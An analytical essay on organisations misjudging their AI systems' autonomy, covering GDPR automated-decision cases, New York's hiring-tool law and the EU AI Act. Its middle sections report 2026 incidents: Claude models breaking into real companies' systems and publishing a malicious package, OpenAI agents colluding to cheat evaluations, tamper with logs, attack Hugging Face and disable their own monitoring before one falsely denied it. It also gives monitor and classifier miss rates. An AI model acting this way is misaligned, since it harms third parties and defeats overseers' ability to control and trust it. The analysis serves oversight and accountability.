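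The ICO uses the term "automated decision-making" inconsistently within this document. It defines the term as having no meaningful human involvement, then applies it to 55% of AI applications in UK finance, which is the Bank of England's 2024 figure for use cases with *some* automated decision-making. Anyone who combined the ICO's definition with this statistic would conclude that more than half of these applications run without meaningful review.

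The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has faced a similar challenge over its automated tools for selecting cases as risks. Its published response lists three concerns that the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had raised. One is that meaningful human intervention does not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst has not yet been able to demonstrate it. These are different failings, because an organisation whose officials review each case carefully but keep no record may be right about its system's autonomy and still be unable to satisfy an inspector. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan under which selection has significant consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.

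### Uber's driver deactivations

The largest case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. CNIL cooperated throughout. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

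In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority considered the effects significant because drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

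Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of what the systems treated as possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Identifying either requires some interpretation. A driver may have taken a detour because of a closed road, and a reviewer who asked could have found this out before the driver lost any work.

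Uber has appealed the decision. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a company statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also reports that Uber has stopped the violations, and that no court has yet given a final judgment.

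Uber's public replies contest only part of the finding about autonomy. The company doesn't appear to deny that software imposed the temporary fraud suspensions, and its point that they were brief concerns how much harm they did. The figure of 126 counts the drivers affected in one year for one type of deactivation, so it leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud and doesn't show who made the decisions. But the company and the regulator flatly disagree about whether a person was involved in permanent deactivations for low ratings, and the appeal may settle which of them is right.

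If the regulator is right about those deactivations, Uber's description of its old system doesn't match what the system did. But that wouldn't show that Uber's managers misjudged the system while it was running. The engineers who set it to block accounts over low ratings presumably knew what they had built, and the public summaries of the decision don't report what executives believed.

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, so the size of the fine doesn't show how much Uber automated. The marketing trade publication PPC Land puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.85% of turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

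### Cases of plain automation

The central question in the Austrian case involving KSV1870, a credit information agency, was whether the law allowed an automated decision. A man had tried to sign up with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, KSV1870 produced an automated credit rating without asking him, and the supplier then automatically refused him a contract. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found the rating unlawful and barred KSV1870 from running such checks on him again without his consent. It also reprimanded both companies for lack of transparency. The decision was not final, and noyb expected an appeal.

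Two organisations can each regard the other as the one that decides. A credit agency may say that it only supplies a score, while its customer treats a low score as settling the matter. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held, as noyb recounts, that a credit score can itself be a prohibited automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it decisively. An agency therefore can't know whether it is making automated decisions unless it knows how its customers use its scores.

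Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for not adequately explaining automated decisions to customers who asked about them. The company's software had rejected their credit card applications even though they had good credit. The fine is not evidence of whether managers knew how much the software decided, because a company can understand its system's autonomy and still fail to explain its decisions to customers.

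These two cases are therefore much weaker evidence of misjudgement than the British recruitment findings. Uber's temporary suspensions are also much weaker evidence if the company accepts that they were automatic. The number of fines under Article 22 is not a count of organisations that were wrong about their AI. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Whether or not that was lawful, those respondents were not claiming that a person had decided.

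### Registers that depend on agencies' own reports

Public bodies increasingly have to list the AI systems they use, which should make misjudgements easier to find. The New York State Comptroller audited state agencies' management of AI in 2025 and found the central guidance inadequate. A 2026 audit covered New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own tools.

An agency that reports its own AI tools can't report one it doesn't know it has, such as a scoring feature that a supplier added to existing case-management software. It may also leave out a tool that it knows about but doesn't regard as AI. The office that compiles the register then receives an incomplete list and can't tell from it what is missing. An auditor could find some of the omissions by comparing the register with contracts and software licences, or by asking front-line staff what they use.

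The UK's register avoids one part of this problem. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effects, or that interact directly with the public. This applies whether or not the software makes the decision, so a department can't leave a tool out by calling it "decision support". By November 2025 the register had more than 100 entries, according to the ICO, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and choosing which tax cases to investigate. Departments still judge for themselves whether a tool's influence is significant.

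Even a complete register would record only how much autonomy organisations say their AI has. The British recruiters could have written in good faith that a person reviews every decision and still been wrong.

### What inspections can establish

Many investigations start with a complaint, so they tend to reach systems whose effects people notice. A driver whose account stops working knows something has happened and may suspect a computer, but a job applicant gets the same rejection whether or not a manager read the application. People also need to know they have grounds to complain, and Dutch research reported by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The ICO learned about the recruiters' mistake because it approached employers itself instead of waiting for rejected candidates to complain.

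Inspections are also slow. Six years passed between the French drivers' complaint and the Uber fine, and the practices had ended by 2022. The decision concerns software that scored drivers and applied thresholds, so it provides little evidence about the agents that companies deploy now. Regulators' announced findings may also be overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis, also reported by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced to date had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

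Regulators have more reason to establish what happened than what managers believed. A decision can be solely automated even if every director thought a person was making it. Beliefs matter for the penalty, because the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. But a company may be negligent because nobody asked how the system worked, and then there may have been no false belief to find. The ICO's recruitment work is valuable partly because the ICO recorded how employers viewed their tools alongside evidence of how they used them.

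Article 22 also gives regulators grounds to look for only one kind of autonomy gap, in which software made a decision that a person was supposed to make. They have no comparable reason to ask whether people are secretly doing work that a company believes it has automated. A data protection authority might well investigate the property company whose leases went to a vendor's typists, but it would be asking who had seen the tenants' details, and would discover the company's mistaken belief about the software only by accident.

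## Cases in which AI laboratories were wrong about their own agents

AI laboratories can watch their agents more closely than almost any other deployer can. They trained the models and can keep a transcript of each run, including every tool call and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their agents had done things the companies thought impossible or had not expected. Nobody at the company noticed some of these incidents for months.

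A laboratory can be wrong about what an agent can access, for example by believing that the agent has no internet connection when it does. An engineer can correct this mistake by testing the connection. A laboratory can also know what the agent can access but be wrong about how it will behave, and this may come to light only when the agent does something unexpected.

### A test environment that was online

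On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

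All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure a model's hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither company knew the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them.

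In the incident that Anthropic considers most damaging, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get into the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It did this in four runs and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get into that company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

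The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The detection lag (the time between a system acting outside what its operator believed possible and the operator finding out) was therefore between 12 and 16 weeks for the earliest incident, almost all of it before the review began. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could not have relied on a complaint to alert it.

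The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since April. Anthropic expanded its monitoring of agents that spring, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but Anthropic generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had nothing else in place to reveal when that configuration was wrong.

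The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. We can't tell from this rate how likely Claude is to attack a real company if it finds itself online. We would also need to know how many of the runs had an open connection, and in how many of those the model had some reason to look beyond its simulated target.

None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. This omission would hardly have mattered on a sealed network, where everything within reach would have been part of the exercise, but it became much more serious because Anthropic was wrong about what Claude could reach. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false claim that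 there is no internet access may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

### What Anthropic changed in September

On 9 September Anthropic published a reassessment that corrected both the number of incidents and its explanation of them.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the omission in August, while assembling material for the evaluation group METR to examine. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for between six and about eight months.

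One incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. During an exercise, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It was supposed to be able to abort the exercise, but when it tried, a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's evaluation software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

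Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is fairly good evidence that there were not dozens more, although the search again relied on an AI system to recognise an incident.

The company's explanation of the models' behaviour changed more fundamentally. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models had been misinformed and had, arguably reasonably, taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

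Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript gave Anthropic good reason for the change. Researchers showed each tool result, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

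The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the network was real, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But the share of reruns in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones, the added evidence should have made it attack less often.

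Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic cautions that its edits could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. The models also tended to continue what they had already been doing, so the reruns may overstate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way from a fresh start.

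Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated the attack as authorised. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of reruns in which the model acted against it fell only from 69% to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These results make the omission from Anthropic's prompts look more important, since a sentence about permission might well have prevented the worst of the incidents.

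In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped on its own. When researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic established that the machines were online within a day of starting its review. It needed nearly seven more weeks and a series of experiments to correct its account of the models' behaviour, and it still has not found a definitive cause. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions and released the one trained without some early exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

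### A message board among isolated agents

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review also began with a false belief about what agents could reach. OpenAI was running many agents in separate sandboxes, or closed computing environments. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 of them were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

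The figures come from an investigation that OpenAI invited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is based on a total of six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation* (2026), the agents had first used the board to help each other cheat on the evaluation. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and their efforts included attempts to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

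OpenAI's mistake was harder to avoid than Anthropic's. A routine check could have found the open connection on Anthropic's test machines, while OpenAI's models escaped through a software vulnerability that nobody had known about. But the message board shows a weakness in checking agents one at a time. Each agent may have had modest reach on its own, and inspecting a single sandbox would have revealed little about what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries.

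The investigators had good access to the agents' transcripts and messages, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Greenblatt says the company defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while the web edition by Wijk and colleagues gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigation left out an episode on 19 July. OpenAI says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

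### Agents with known access and unexpected behaviour

In other cases the operator knew about the agent's access and was wrong about what the agent would do with it. In the clearest example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

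Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs in AISI's exercise, compared with roughly 0.004% in Anthropic's July review. The AISI figure is more informative about behaviour, because internet access was available in all 43 runs. But it comes from a single exercise with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so we can't infer from it how often Mythos 5 would overstep in other work.

A month after its reassessment, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee was supposed to restrict, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says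 the impact was minimal and considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins.

These cases make it easy to confuse what an agent can reach with what it does. A manager who sees a limit on an agent's web tool may assume that the agent cannot reach anything beyond that limit. If the agent can get to a blocked page another way, the limit works only as long as the agent complies with it.

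On 20 October, OpenAI reported two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

This confusion was over granted autonomy. The people who gave the instructions presumably didn't think they were authorising any change to the monitoring, but the agents acted as though they had. The false denial also matters, because a busy supervisor might well check what an agent has done by asking it.

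### How long it took to find out

Five of the cases have dates that put some limit on the delay:

| Case | When the agent acted | What happened later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the three July cases | April | Anthropic found it on 24 July | 12–16 weeks |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August or early September | 6 to about 8 months |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Anthropic detected and reported it | about 2 months |
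| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–13 July | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July | at most about 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | 2–4 months |

Only the intervals for April and January measure detection time alone. In the police tip, one of the unintended actions from Anthropic's internal work, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the police.

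The Medicare case is even more ambiguous. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have misjudged its agent's behaviour for up to four months. But if it discovered the breach in June and told nobody until September, it misjudged the agent only briefly, and the rest of the delay was a failure to report.

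An average calculated from OpenAI's disclosures would have the same problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases that the company had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. We can't treat the months between these incidents and their publication as detection lags, because a company may investigate an incident, fix the cause and notify the people affected before it publishes.

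### Are these only problems with tests?

The obvious objection is that most of these incidents happened in tests, under conditions that an ordinary deployer would never create. Anthropic had told its models to hack something and had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that its released products have. In at least one case the task had also become impossible. The company thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. As some evidence for this, it ran the cybersecurity filters from its released model Claude Fable 5 over the transcripts of the first three incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

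Another safeguard, Claude Code's "auto mode", did less well. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The classifier would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% by the research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run may have looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

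The objection is right that these incidents don't show how often a customer's coding agent will break into another company. But Anthropic's mistake about what the model could reach had nothing to do with the model's instructions or safeguards. An ordinary company could just as easily wrongly believe that its agent has no connection to the customer database. A laboratory also has more reason than usual to check an agent's connections when it has switched the safeguards off because, as Anthropic acknowledges, testing a model in this state is safe only if the environment contains it.

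Some mistakes happened outside tests. Anthropic's October cases include internal use, and OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring after routine instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake in regular operations, though it concerned safeguards rather than an agent's autonomy. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The case shows that a laboratory can have the wrong controls in place for eleven months and lose the records that might have revealed the mistake.

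A stronger reply to the objection is that laboratories are the best-placed observers. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts, rerun its models from any point and examine their internal workings. A retailer that rents an agent from a vendor may have only a log of completed tasks. If Anthropic took more than six months to notice that an agent had broken into someone else's machine, the retailer would probably take at least as long to notice a comparable mistake.

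This reply supports a conclusion about how hard the errors are to notice, but gives little evidence of how common they are. Laboratories run new models many thousands of times in unusual environments, so they have far more opportunities to make such mistakes than a shop with one refund agent. They may also be bad at noticing some kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic ran part of its existing offline monitoring over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions and would probably have missed the incident.

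Laboratories also have an interest in how their incidents look, and they decide how much outsiders see. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR's agreement with Anthropic over the four break-ins allows a somewhat broader investigation than the six-day one at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information.

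### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's broader judgements about its models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR examined the first in October and the second in November.

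Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, as a best guess, but bases this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

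If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, even if their behaviour stays the same. If it is low because the safeguards work, Anthropic has more grounds to extend its agents' autonomy. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The incidents give some support to METR's doubts, since Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem with Mythos 5 and its first search missed the January break-in.

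The November disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. METR also said the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

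This measures autonomy only indirectly, because research could go twice as fast whether a person approved every step or agents worked alone for days. But a laboratory that underestimates how much its AI contributes will probably struggle to judge how much the AI does without anyone checking.

Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Outsiders can do little to check whether current models have crossed the threshold, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

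## The explanation from incentives

If the British recruiters had realised that their software was making decisions, they would have had to tell candidates so and add legal safeguards. Their mistake saved them work, and it is natural to suspect that this is why they made it. The suspicion can be set out as an argument:

1. Someone gains from describing an AI system as more autonomous, or less autonomous, than it is.
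2. They have discretion over the description.
3. Few people check the description against what the system does.
4. Descriptions therefore drift towards whichever version pays.

An organisation can gain from either understating or overstating its AI's autonomy. An employer that must audit any software that makes decisions has a reason to say its software only assists, while a start-up that raises money by promising automation benefits from claiming that its software does everything. A company could have both incentives and describe the same product to investors as autonomous and to a regulator as a tool for staff.

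### A law that depends on how much the software counts

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of the argument, because an employer's duties depend on how it describes its own hiring process. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that uses AI or statistical methods to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. These decisions include early screening as well as the final choice (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

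DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains what "substantially assist or replace" means under the city's rules. A tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring job applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight and gives experience and a writing sample 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. The law covers the first employer's tool but not the second's, and applicants have no way to tell which employer's tool is covered. Hiring managers also rarely calculate percentages. If a manager at the second company reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores, the score counts for much more than 30%,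 whatever the company's policy is.

Employers have a lot to gain from staying outside Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day. But an employer that complies may face larger costs. The audit has to report impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool with a bad result, but a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

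Employers' discretion over the description is also well documented. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and on public comments on the city's draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had commented on the civil society side, so they weren't neutral, but readers can check the public comments for themselves.

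### What employers posted

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job applicant might. They found that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

The researchers were careful not to call these figures evidence of mass evasion, though they look like it. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it keeps private. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

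Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. We would expect this if employers describe their tools in whatever way keeps them exempt, but also if most of those employers had no such tool. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had given that company a reason to change its practice, and its description was accurate. Another employer posted a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool, but it also posted an audit, so it had done much of the work that an exemption would have spared it.

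A later search found more audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, but they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Such software often, but not always, includes automated screening, so we can't treat the difference between the two percentages as the share of companies that misdescribed their tools.

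There is better evidence that employers respond to the risk of publishing audit results. All but nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Those clients knew the law applied, so they had not misjudged their software's role.

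### One problem among 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 over its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. They also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to send the complaint to the employer.

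The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Because the department mostly waits for complaints, it wouldn't see much evidence of non-compliance, particularly if three-quarters of the calls are misdirected.

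The comparison between one problem and 17 shows that the city checked poorly, but not that employers misdescribed their tools. The possible violations included problems with the auditors' independence, the data they used and how companies posted the results, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so they had at least treated the law as relevant to them. An employer that decides its software doesn't count has no audit for an inspector to read. A newsletter containing the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025) reports that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

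New York therefore provides good evidence that employers gain from describing a tool's role as modest, that they choose the description themselves and that few people check it. The evidence that descriptions drift from actual practice as a result is much weaker. Establishing that would require comparing the weight employers say they give a score with the choices their managers make. The British regulator's work on recruitment came closer to this comparison and found that most employers who called their tools "decision support" were probably wrong. British employers had a similar incentive, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions that began as GDPR Article 22.

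### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar test. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk, and their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption is open to a system intended to do one of four things:

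- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

As in New York, the organisation that benefits from the exemption makes the initial judgement, but the Act gives it less discretion. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so software that ranks job applicants by their likely performance would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption, whereas a tool that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify easily. The provider must also document its reasoning. Under Article 49(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, it must register the exempted system in an EU database before putting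 it on the market. Regulators would then at least have a list of the providers that had declared themselves exempt, which New York lacks.

The larger weakness is that the provider assesses what it intends the system to do, while deployers decide how to use it. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that summarises benefit applications, and registers it as preparatory. Caseworkers under pressure start copying the summary's last line into their decisions. The vendor registered the tool honestly, but the benefits office may still consult that entry to find out how much its software decides.

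Nobody can yet say how providers will use the exemption in Article 6(3). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk duties under Annex III, 16 months later than planned. None of the 11 changes it lists amends Article 6(3). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, so it includes Article 6, which is in section 1.

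### Companies that sold human work as AI

Companies that sell automation have the opposite incentive, and US authorities have brought cases in which the alleged exaggeration was enormous.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The office alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he told investors the app worked without human intervention except in "edge cases". According to prosecutors, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million. He is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

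If the allegations are true, Nate accurately measured how much autonomy its AI exercised, using a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard and told staff to keep the rate secret, justifying this by calling the data a trade secret.

The case against Presto Automation is more useful for understanding how misleading figures arise. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying them.

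In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. The version built on its own technology transcribed the customer's speech for a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India, who entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, a person still had to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto nonetheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The figure counted orders that restaurant staff had not touched, even if workers abroad had. A restaurant manager might reasonably find this useful, because it shows how much work their own employees no longer do. But an investor who read it as a measure of what the software did would have been almost completely wrong.

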